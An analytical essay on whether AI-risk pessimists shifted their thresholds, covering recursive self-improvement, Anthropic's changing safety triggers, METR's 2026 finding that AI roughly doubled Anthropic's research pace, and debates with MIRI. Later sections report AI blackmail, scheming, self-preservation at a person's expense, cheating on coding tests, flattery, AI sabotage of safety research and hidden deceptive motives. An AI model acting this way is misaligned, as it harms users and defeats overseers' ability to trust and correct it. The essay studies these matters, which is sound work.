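Researchers also kept discussing the idea in the intervening years. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the purpose of Yudkowsky's institute was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) reviewed the literature on self-improving software, including its computational limits and the security problems it would raise.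 Bostrom, Karnofsky and Cotra had all published their versions before anyone tested GPT-4 for replication, so replication looks like the newer threshold.

This is good evidence for the constancy defence, if its defenders don't claim too much. These writers agreed that the important threshold is AI that improves AI, but they set it at different levels of capability. Good's 1965 machine beats everyone at everything. Karnofsky's can automate all of science, while Yudkowsky thought something short of a competent AI theorist might be enough. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and for AI that builds a new system as well as AI that edits its own files. That is a sensible way to describe a continuous process, but it would let a pessimist move the danger from AI that writes most of the code to AI that does most of the research,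 then to AI that does all of it, and still call it the same threshold.

Bostrom's crossover, the point at which AI accounts for more than half of AI progress, shows that this is a practical problem. If the pace of progress at Anthropic had exactly doubled and AI explained the whole increase, AI would account for half of today's progress. The true share may be somewhat lower, because METR found that the pace had not quite doubled and that AI probably explained most, but not all, of the increase. It may also be higher, because AI was already helping during the earlier period. By this rough estimate, Anthropic might be just short of the crossover or just past it.

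However, Bostrom was thinking of a system that improves itself, whereas people still choose what Anthropic's models work on. Pessimists who rely on his threshold should decide now whether a laboratory like Anthropic meets it.

### "The pessimists" are mostly different people

Most of the apparent movement from one threshold to the next comes from comparing the views of different people. OpenAI worried about GPT-2 as a developer deciding what to publish. The letter's signatories were a mixed group that included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, had spent years arguing against Yudkowsky's view that takeoff would be sudden. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side of that debate, whose 2018 essay revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

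Cotra is a clear example of someone who did not move the threshold. Her 2022 scenario depended on AI doing research, and in 2026 she was estimating how much AI speeds research up.

Yudkowsky's position on superintelligence has been consistent since 2001, although his reasons have changed. The AI researcher Richard Ngo told him, in the notes of their *3rd discussion*, that his old claims about self-improvement resembled his current claims about consequentialism (roughly, that a capable AI will choose whatever actions best achieve its goals). Ngo thought that in both cases Yudkowsky took one powerful abstraction and neglected how messy it becomes in the real world. Both sets of claims led Yudkowsky to predict a dramatic jump, with little time for people to learn and prepare. If Ngo is right, Yudkowsky kept his conclusion while replacing part of the argument for it, which is a fair reason for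 suspicion but a different fault from moving the threshold.

His earlier change, from nanotechnology to AI, did replace one danger with another. But it doesn't fit the critics' pattern either, because the nanotechnology he feared didn't arrive when he predicted, so nobody got to see whether it was deadly.

Yoshua Bengio is a better candidate for the charge of shifting the goalposts. He was among the first to sign the pause letter, and in 2026 he co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper on automated AI research. When he explained his signature in 2023, he said the easily predicted near-term risks were disinformation and political manipulation, and he treated dangerous autonomous AI as a possibility nobody could rule out. So he asked for caution at one threshold and later gave a more detailed warning about another. He had not predicted that a model slightly better than GPT-4 would bring catastrophe,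 so the arrival of better models refuted little. It should still have made him slightly less worried about the next step up in scale.

In 2023, the staff who moved from ARC to METR were studying whether AI could replicate itself, and by 2026 they were studying how it accelerates research. They had described replication as a reason to test AI, so the shift looks more like a change in research priorities than an attempt to rescue a failed forecast.

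### What the early writers got wrong about the route

Yudkowsky was badly wrong about how people would build powerful AI. In a note he added to *The Plan to Singularity* after founding his institute in 2000, he wrote that a private research team would design a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself from a modest start. According to Garfinkel, he expected his own small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute began designing a new programming language, Flare, for the purpose. In the debate with Hanson, he still imagined a few programmers with "a brain in a box in a basement". Garfinkel admits that he picked the examples to show a particular weakness and that a full survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky.

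*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* tries to avoid that problem by taking both men's predictions from one long document and scoring them by how much the outcome would have surprised someone who believed them. Hanson did much better on computing power. Yudkowsky thought a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. But the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and most of the progress depended on it. Hanson also expected AI designs to become more alike and developers to find it easy to share improvements, as they do.

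But Hanson also made some bad predictions. He thought well of Cyc, a project that tried to build intelligence by entering millions of facts by hand, while Yudkowsky correctly expected it to fail. Hanson also thought it slightly more likely that scanned and simulated human brains would come before AI written by programmers. Some readers disputed other parts of the scoring. One argued that a few modern papers would have helped researchers in 2008 more than a shipment of modern chips, since they didn't yet know how to use so much computing power. The reviewer found it painful to extract clear predictions because both men wrote so much and so loosely.

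These mistakes weaken some parts of the pessimists' case more than others. If intelligence needs enormous data centres, no one will secretly build a world-beating AI in a basement, because governments can see the buildings and count the chips. A self-improving AI also has to wait for long training runs and can't rewrite its own code overnight. The mistakes therefore remove much of the support for a takeoff within days and for one project leaving all the others behind. A sudden takeoff was central to many early arguments for catastrophe, and Garfinkel notes that many people in the field have since stopped finding it convincing.

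The claim about the threshold itself assumes only that AI able to do AI research will speed up that research, and that people will then struggle to keep control. It doesn't require the AI to be small or its code to be written by hand. The need for computing power even supports the claim in one respect, because a company with enough chips to train such a model can also run a huge number of copies of it. Karnofsky and Cotra based their versions on trained neural networks and arrived at nearly the same threshold. Both knew the earlier work well, so this is not independent confirmation, but it does show that the threshold can be defended without assuming a small, handwritten AI built in a basement.

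Yudkowsky was confident about the path AI development would take, and he was wrong. His present confidence that it will end in doom rests on the same kind of abstract reasoning, so his errors are a good reason not to accept on his authority that doom is nearly certain. But they don't show what will happen when AI takes over AI research.

### Moving the date

Critics often count missed dates as moved goalposts. SuperintelligenceRecord, an anonymous archive of failed predictions about AI, lists Good's 1965 forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. The archive rightly marks the forecast as closed and incorrect. Good badly underestimated how hard the machine would be to build, but his prediction about what it would do was not tested, because nobody built one.

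The "AI 2027" scenario is the best recent example of predicted dates moving while the capability stays the same. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025. In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, then takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of two endings, the developers fail to slow down, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

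When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo already thought 2028 was a better guess than 2027, and some of his co-authors expected it to take longer. At the end of 2025, the group published a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its old model had. Some commentators took this as a retreat by the doomsayers. During 2026, the group moved its estimates earlier.

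Every revision still placed the danger after AI has taken over AI research. Someone who only wanted to protect a prediction would have little reason to move its date closer, since an earlier date makes it easier to be proved wrong. The forecasters also changed their estimates before the original deadline had passed, which made it easier for others to judge their reasons than if they had explained the change only afterward.

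Forecasters can still avoid refutation by changing their dates. A group that always expects automated research in about three years could go untested for decades, just as Good's successors could keep postponing his machine. To prevent this, forecasters have to describe the capability clearly enough for outsiders to recognise it when it arrives. AI 2027 defines its milestones by comparing AI with the best human programmers and researchers, and estimates how much each would speed up AI progress. If AI passes those milestones at any date and people remain comfortably in control for years afterwards, the scenario will have been refuted, even if its deadline has been moved.

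## A written threshold, from 2023 to its crossing in 2026

Anthropic changed which capability counts as its threshold, whereas the AI 2027 forecasters kept the capability and moved their dates. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating early signs of self-replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards and added a trigger for AI research. This is the best documented change of threshold in the dispute, because the company had written the old threshold down and explained why it was dropping it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the revisions since.

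### The trigger of 2023

Under the first version of the policy, a model would need a stricter package of safeguards, called ASL-3, once it showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously. Anthropic defined these early signs as succeeding at half of a set of tasks that would each take a specialist about two to eight hours. The tasks would help show whether a model could, for example, raise money through fraud, find its way around computer systems and stop people from shutting it down. Anthropic offered five tasks as placeholders and expected to replace them.

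Careful readers disagreed about where this seemingly precise threshold was. When Anthropic tested its model Claude 3 Opus, it called a 50% score on five tasks a "yellow line", a warning that the real threshold might be close. A safety advocate accused the company of turning a red line into a yellow one after the fact. Other readers went back to the original wording and concluded that the threshold had always been a score on the whole class of tasks that the five represented, not on the five themselves. The advocate apologised and corrected the accusation. Since someone who had studied the policy got this wrong, accusations of moving the goalposts that rest on memory deserve little trust.

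When Anthropic downgraded replication to a checkpoint in October 2024, it said its tests showed that its models were still far enough from the thresholds. An employee conceded that the tests had drawn out significantly less than the models could do, but thought the models were too far below the thresholds for this to matter. So the change doesn't fit the pattern critics describe, in which AI reaches the danger threshold without causing harm and somebody then moves the threshold.

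A more suspicious reader could say that Anthropic changed the threshold because it saw that its next models were close to reaching the old one. Models would probably have reached it by now, since the best systems can complete tasks that take experts hours to days. But Anthropic already has ASL-3 protections in place under a separate threshold for chemical and biological weapons. So nobody has seen what would happen if the company released such models without those protections, and the lack of a disaster only weakly supports its judgement about replication.

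### Safety advocates made the charge too

Some of the people most worried about AI objected to the change. One of them asked in an online discussion why Anthropic no longer thought that self-replication called for ASL-3, and why it had replaced it with a much riskier capability. This person wrote that self-replication was already concerning, but that AI able to do AI research could lead to loss of control or extinction. On this view, a company should tighten its safeguards before AI can automate research.

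A member of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, objected instead that Anthropic had replaced a number with a description. The 2023 policy set the threshold at a 50% score, whereas the new one referred to AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerate progress, and left the company to argue each time that its models fell short. The member warned that this would make it easy to shift the goalposts as models improved. Another participant agreed that the new policy was vaguer, but pointed out that the old one had been less exact than it looked, because Anthropic had always meant to change the tasks.

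The revision moved the threshold to a more advanced capability, which drew the charge of shifting the goalposts from two opposite sides. A critic of the pessimists can see a false alarm replaced by a new alarm, while the safety advocates saw a company giving itself room to keep building.

The advocates' complaint is awkward for the critics, because these pessimists had not moved their own threshold and attacked Anthropic for moving its. A critic can cite October 2024 against one company's policy, but needs other evidence about pessimists in general. However, the advocates did not explain what a model that could copy itself but not improve itself would do that was bad enough to need ASL-3.

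### Six versions of the trigger

| Effective from | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Early signs of self-replication call for stricter safeguards |
| October 2024 | Self-replication becomes a checkpoint, and AI research becomes a trigger |
| March 2025 | The AI research trigger splits into two levels: doing all of an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically accelerating progress |
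| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the whole policy |
| April 2026 | Anthropic rewords the test for automated research to fit its intention better |
| July 2026 | Anthropic rewords the test again, so that progress has to be faster than it used to be, and not only faster than it would be without AI |

The March 2025 split separated two dangers that a single trigger had combined. Anthropic explained in a May update that the lower level was mostly about sabotage by AI systems working inside the company. The upper level was about speed. Clymer and colleagues drew nearly the same distinction that year.

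By July 2026 the policy had a separate entry for the threat of sabotage and no longer had a level for entry-level research. The sabotage entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for deception. The changelog describes the February revision only as a comprehensive rewrite, so it doesn't show why Anthropic removed the research level or whether any model had reached it. The policy used to include an earlier threshold that was easier to measure, and Anthropic says in the same document that it may be sensible to add such thresholds.

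In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each new capability level by the time it built models at the level below. It did so because capability thresholds don't naturally come in neat levels, and it committed instead to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That may be more practical, but it weakens the best protection against moved goalposts, which is to agree on the test before anyone knows the result.

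On the day of the February 2026 rewrite, an Anthropic employee published a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defending the company's freedom to make such changes. The employee wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said explicitly that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The employee also acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. A company that reserves the right to change its rules does not break its word by changing them, but outsiders should give those rules less weight from the start.

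### What counts as crossing the threshold

Since July 8, 2026, Anthropic has considered the threshold for automated AI research met in either of two cases. One is that its models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes, or expects, overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
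- That rate is also double the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, which together make a 9-fold gain. Yearly gains multiply, so a year at the doubled rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

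In this example, if computing power still only triples because AI can't build data centres any faster, the remaining 27-fold gain has to come from better algorithms. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. AI would therefore have to triple the pace of that progress, which is at the top of Cotra's estimate that ideas would have to arrive two to three times as fast.

In 2024, Anthropic had put dramatic acceleration at a gain of roughly 1,000-fold in a year. The 9-fold year is only an illustration, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily make the threshold easier to reach. Both figures can follow from the same rule, two years' progress in one, if they assume different gains in a normal year. For example, if a normal year brought a 32-fold gain, the rule would require about 1,000-fold.

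The July revision did change the rule. Anthropic had been asked internally and in discussion what would follow if the pace of progress held steady or slowed, but would have been far slower without AI. Suppose shortages of chips and ideas would have cut the normal gain from 9-fold a year to 3-fold, but help from AI keeps it at 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since two years of 3-fold gains make a 9-fold gain, but no acceleration would be visible in the results. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because a steady trend might well stay steady. It added that it meant the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

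That admission deserves some credit, but the timing of the change will look bad to anyone who distrusts the company. Anthropic narrowed the definition one week before July 15, the date of the models that METR later thought might have crossed the threshold. Nothing public shows that the company did this to avoid a crossing, and even with the narrower definition, it declared the threshold met four months later.

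Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all its critical AI development work, have AI search the logs for threats, run ambitious security research projects, and publish progress reports on these efforts. It says it cannot by itself guarantee that AI this advanced will be safe. It promises to delay development only under certain conditions, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. In that case it would wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead.

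Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says a developer at this point should be able to show that even malicious insiders, up to and including its chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also be suspicious of its own safety evidence, because AI systems may have done much of the research behind it and could have manipulated the results. This is close to pessimists' worry about sabotaged research, and it is a better guide to what Anthropic fears than the number two.

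### From "very low" risk to a plausible crossing

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and accepted the conclusion, but on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

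In August, Anthropic still judged that its models had not met the threshold, but it was less confident than before. According to a news report carried by Webull, one reason was that the company's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning its models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement.

The public version of the August report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have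 been more informative than "less than two".

A measurement this uncertain can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, but whether Anthropic told the public that it was below a threshold depended on that difference. A company that can choose how to round a number has some of the same freedom as a pessimist choosing how to reinterpret a prediction.

In its formal review of November 5, METR judged that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

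### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's main assessment came out on the same day. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. The evaluators neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

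The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR compared how fast that number had risen since October 2025 with its rate of increase from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |
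| The index, in METR's main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The index, under other assumptions | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | |

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on which models the evaluators include and how they assume difficulty varies between tasks. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. According to METR, the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

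Adding Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so unreleased models could appear on the same timeline as the others. Outsiders can't reproduce that timeline from product launches alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the newer internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz accepts that this view was once reasonable, and one could argue for it from the public models alone.

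METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. This is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

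In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to her rough guess that AI must be multiplying researchers' work tenfold. METR reasonably treated the polls as very loose evidence, since staff voted with emoji reactions. Even if the figure is right, the company could be improving its models only twice as fast. A researcher can set up ten experiments in the time it used to take to set up one, but still wait just as long for the computers to run them and find nothing useful in the results.

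METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers reported early signs of such contributions. The acceleration so far has come mainly from AI helping people, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if AI replaced them.

### How far to trust a redacted report

METR decided its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided what evidence METR could publish. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This is the information an outsider would most want when judging whether the feedback loop is likely to accelerate. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. Someone who fears an AI race should take that reason seriously, but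 withholding the information also protects Anthropic's trade secrets.

Publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it. The METR team was not unanimous. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

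METR disclosed pressures on its own judgement. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division.

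One reason to take the finding seriously is that many of the people who made it had not expected it, so they were probably not looking to confirm their fears. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Was the threshold crossed in November?

Early in November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra argued that the company appeared to have crossed it already. She works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. She reasoned that METR had found a doubling, that AI was probably the main cause of the current pace, and that this was what the policy described.

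The public figures don't quite establish her reading, though it is a natural one. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, so the actual pace is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7 times, what Anthropic would expect without AI. The policy appears to require a doubling of both the old pace and the pace expected without AI, and this example meets only the first condition. Cotra's summary of the rule mentions only the comparison with the past.

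The comparison with the past is also uncertain. Anthropic's rule refers to the fastest extended progress the company had seen without much help from AI, whereas METR used the average pace over one nineteen-month period. METR warns that this period may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had an earlier, faster stretch, the acceleration would be less than twofold by the company's own standard.

The company did not need to resolve any of this, because its rule is also met if it *expects* a doubling. Its November 10 declaration rested on that expectation, not on what it had observed in current models, so it is compatible with the company's statement a day earlier that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold. The policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Oddly, that requirement does not yet apply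 if the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has.

Anthropic also had mixed incentives when it wrote the declaration. Companies selling shares have a legal reason to disclose risks generously, since investors can sue over what a filing leaves out. They may also benefit from telling investors that their technology is improving extraordinarily fast. On the other hand, the declaration brought pressure to slow down, and a company interested only in sales could have kept writing "not yet by a factor of 2". The declaration is good evidence that Anthropic expects AI to double its progress, but it isn't independent evidence that AI will do so.

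### Other companies put the line elsewhere

OpenAI made a change much like Anthropic's. Its safety framework of December 2023 treated self-replication and automated AI research as parts of one category, model autonomy. The April 2025 revision made AI self-improvement a category with its own thresholds and moved self-replication to a list of subjects for further research. The two companies reached the same view within six months, which is some evidence that people in the field had changed their minds for shared reasons, though the companies' safety staff read the same papers and know one another.

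The 2025 framework has two levels. A model reaches "high" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches "critical" if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also distinguishes acceleration from automation. One level applies when using AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The other applies when AI can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same total cost. Anthropic would act when AI could do this work at five times the cost of its staff, so on this point its trigger should come earlier.

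A laboratory whose progress had doubled because of AI would be equally dangerous whichever company's rule applied to it, but the rules would classify it differently. It would have reached Anthropic's threshold but would be well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "critical" level. Under Google DeepMind's rule, it might or might not count as "substantially" faster.

### What a safeguard trigger reveals about danger

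Companies choose triggers partly for convenience. Anthropic says it tests for automated AI research, and not yet for automated research in energy or weapons, partly because AI is probably better at AI research and partly because that ability is easier to assess. It also cites a danger: automated AI research could make every other threat develop very quickly. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed, so they can't assume the trigger is the company's estimate of where catastrophe begins.

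A company's explanation for moving a trigger is more informative than the trigger. In 2024 Anthropic in effect admitted that it had misjudged the threat from models that can replicate themselves, and critics can fairly ask what else it has misjudged. But it had never predicted that such a model would cause a catastrophe, so it had no failed prediction to defend.

The threshold's crossing in November 2026 is evidence about whether AI will speed up AI research, not about whether people will lose control. Anthropic's declaration is therefore not a sign that catastrophe is near, and an uneventful crossing does not mean that a prediction of catastrophe failed.

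Anthropic's next revision will deserve more suspicion than the one in 2024, when the company moved the replication trigger before reporting that any model had reached it. If it now raises the threshold for AI research from a doubling to, say, a fivefold speed-up, it will be doing so after announcing that the existing threshold had been crossed.

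## What the pessimists' view predicted about AI short of the threshold

Anthropic's threshold measures how fast AI improves, so crossing it can't test the claim that advanced AI will escape human control. Current models are a better test, if the pessimists' theory implied anything about them. Barnett and colleagues say it implied nothing anyone could check. But pessimists had been writing for years about why it would be hard to give a machine the right goals, and language models are the first machines general enough to compare with those writings.

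### Did pessimists expect AI to misunderstand us?

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever its user specifies. In his example, your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so you tell it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she may fall out of a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if whatever grants it shares all the standards you would use to judge the result.

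Language models don't behave like this. If you ask one for help getting your mother out of a fire, it will not suggest blowing up the building. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) concluded that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should now think AI is easier to align (to give the aims we want) than they used to.

Barnett claimed that MIRI, where all three worked, had expected trouble with specifying values, which means producing something usable that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can. He explicitly denied claiming that MIRI had expected AI not to understand human values, though people often read him that way. An AI that understands our values might still lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 gives sensible answers when people ask it whether an outcome is good, and it usually does what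 they meant. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had never thought, at any time since 1996, that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting human values into the AI's preferences. He wrote that better predictions help with this only in the way that smoother ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Soares and Bensinger also said that making AI care had always been the main difficulty.

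The older texts, which both sides quote, contain both ideas:

| Text | Specifying values is hard | Making AI care is a separate problem |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's story, 2007 | A safe wish would have to contain an entire human morality | Not discussed directly: the device isn't an AI and has no mind |
| Soares's paper on value learning, 2016 | Safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task" | A machine that understands its designers' intentions won't necessarily act on them |
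| MIRI's research agenda, 2017 | Writing out people's full intentions for a machine is implausible, even for simple tasks | A system that can work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them |
| Soares's talk, 2017 | The serious question is how to ensure that the objectives we specify are correct | The AI must also be correctly connected to the objective |

Yudkowsky is therefore right that MIRI didn't expect superintelligence to misunderstand us, and that its staff wrote about the problem of making AI care about what we want long before GPT-4. Barnett is also right that they described specification as a serious problem in itself. The 2017 agenda even proposed that machines could learn values from data, much as they learn to recognise cats, and language models learned what people want in roughly this way.

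Soares's talk is the most awkward text for MIRI. He described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Bensinger explained that the example was a puzzle for theorists, because nobody could formally describe a powerful machine that would fill the cauldron, stop, and cause no serious side effects. He said MIRI had not been predicting that real systems would fail at small chores, and conceded that it should have put more emphasis on the problem of getting an AI to adopt the intended goal. His explanation fits MIRI's mathematical work, but listeners who heard "realistic" could reasonably have expected early general-purpose AI to behave like the broom, and so far it mostly hasn't.

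### How much should they have changed their minds?

Soares said in 2023 that choosing what the AI should aim for was less than 20% of the problem. On that estimate, more than 80% would remain even if language models had completely solved the part Barnett had in mind. But the passages quoted from 2016 and 2017 give no figure, and a reader might well have guessed a larger share.

Soares also denied that GPT-4 had solved even this part. He thought that being able to answer moral questions as well as an ordinary person isn't enough to produce a goal that a superintelligence could safely pursue to the limit. Barnett asked him to name something that people could do and the next models couldn't. Soares replied that if a model trained only on text from before 1991 were asked what superintelligent machines should do, he didn't expect it to come up with the proposals that pessimists later devised,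 such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. This prediction could turn out to be false, but it tests a model's originality more than its safety, and Soares admitted that it was only loosely connected to the ability in question.

MIRI's clearest mistake was about the order in which abilities would arrive. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Bensinger acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched people in general scientific ability. Chris van Merwijk, one of Kovarik's co-authors, defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that the remark was about time. It compared AI to chess programs, which took a few decades to go from making legal moves to beating grandmasters, so it could still turn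 out to be right. Even if it does, the expectation about the order of abilities was wrong.

This mistake matters because an AI that understands language early gives people tools they might not otherwise have had. One participant suggested making AI systems reason in ordinary text so that people can check the reasoning. Yudkowsky agreed that this made language models a small reason for hope. He saw a much larger reason for pessimism in developers' use of deep learning, which produces systems whose workings nobody can read. Others may disagree about how much each should count, but he did say which made him more hopeful and which made him less.

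*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by another pessimist, puts the risk that a model trained purely to predict text might turn into an agent with aims of its own at 1–5%, down from the author's earlier 5–10%. The author lowered the estimate because such models have remained predictors even as developers made them much larger, but still thinks alignment is hard for other reasons. Under the modest version of the critics' argument, pessimists should make this kind of change.

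The two sides also disagree about whether good behaviour in training is evidence of good motives. Bensinger argued that training corrects false beliefs far more reliably than bad preferences. An AI that is wrong about physics will make mistakes, and training will penalise them. But suppose developers try to build an AI whose goal is to make diamonds, and instead get one whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. If it realises that making diamonds is the best way to achieve its goal, it will make them and earn the same reward as an AI that values diamonds.

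Another participant replied that developers choose the training examples, so they can penalise dishonesty as precisely as factual errors. That is true of any dishonesty they can detect, but it does not help with the case Bensinger was describing, a motive that has no effect on behaviour until the AI is much more powerful.

Kovarik, in the same discussion, accepted that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, but he worried that more powerful ones might stop caring under pressure. He said he would change his mind if developers could make models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, even without extra input or output filters. Researchers can check this on any new model, so at least one pessimist has named evidence that would reassure him and that could be observed before superintelligence.

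### Six kinds of misbehaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that training gives AI alien drives that only mostly coincide with being helpful. In the online supplement to their book, they list six kinds of case as evidence:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote computer worms and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
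- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT flattered its users to an extreme degree after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues answer that all this behaviour is human, since people cheat, flatter and blackmail, and Hitler was a person. They therefore think it fits a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. They add that the behaviour is rare, since most chatbots, like most people, are not wildly antisemitic. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making people more intelligent, so Barnett and colleagues argue that the two should also accept superintelligent AI if it is morally similar to us.

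The point about human behaviour is a good argument against the word "alien", but it is weaker as reassurance, because people with ordinary human drives have done terrible things when they had enough power. S.K., a forum user who replied to the essay line by line, adds that superintelligent people would at least keep most human instincts. He also points out that nobody had to trick Grok. An employee had added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and a person given the same instruction almost certainly would not have started calling himself Hitler.

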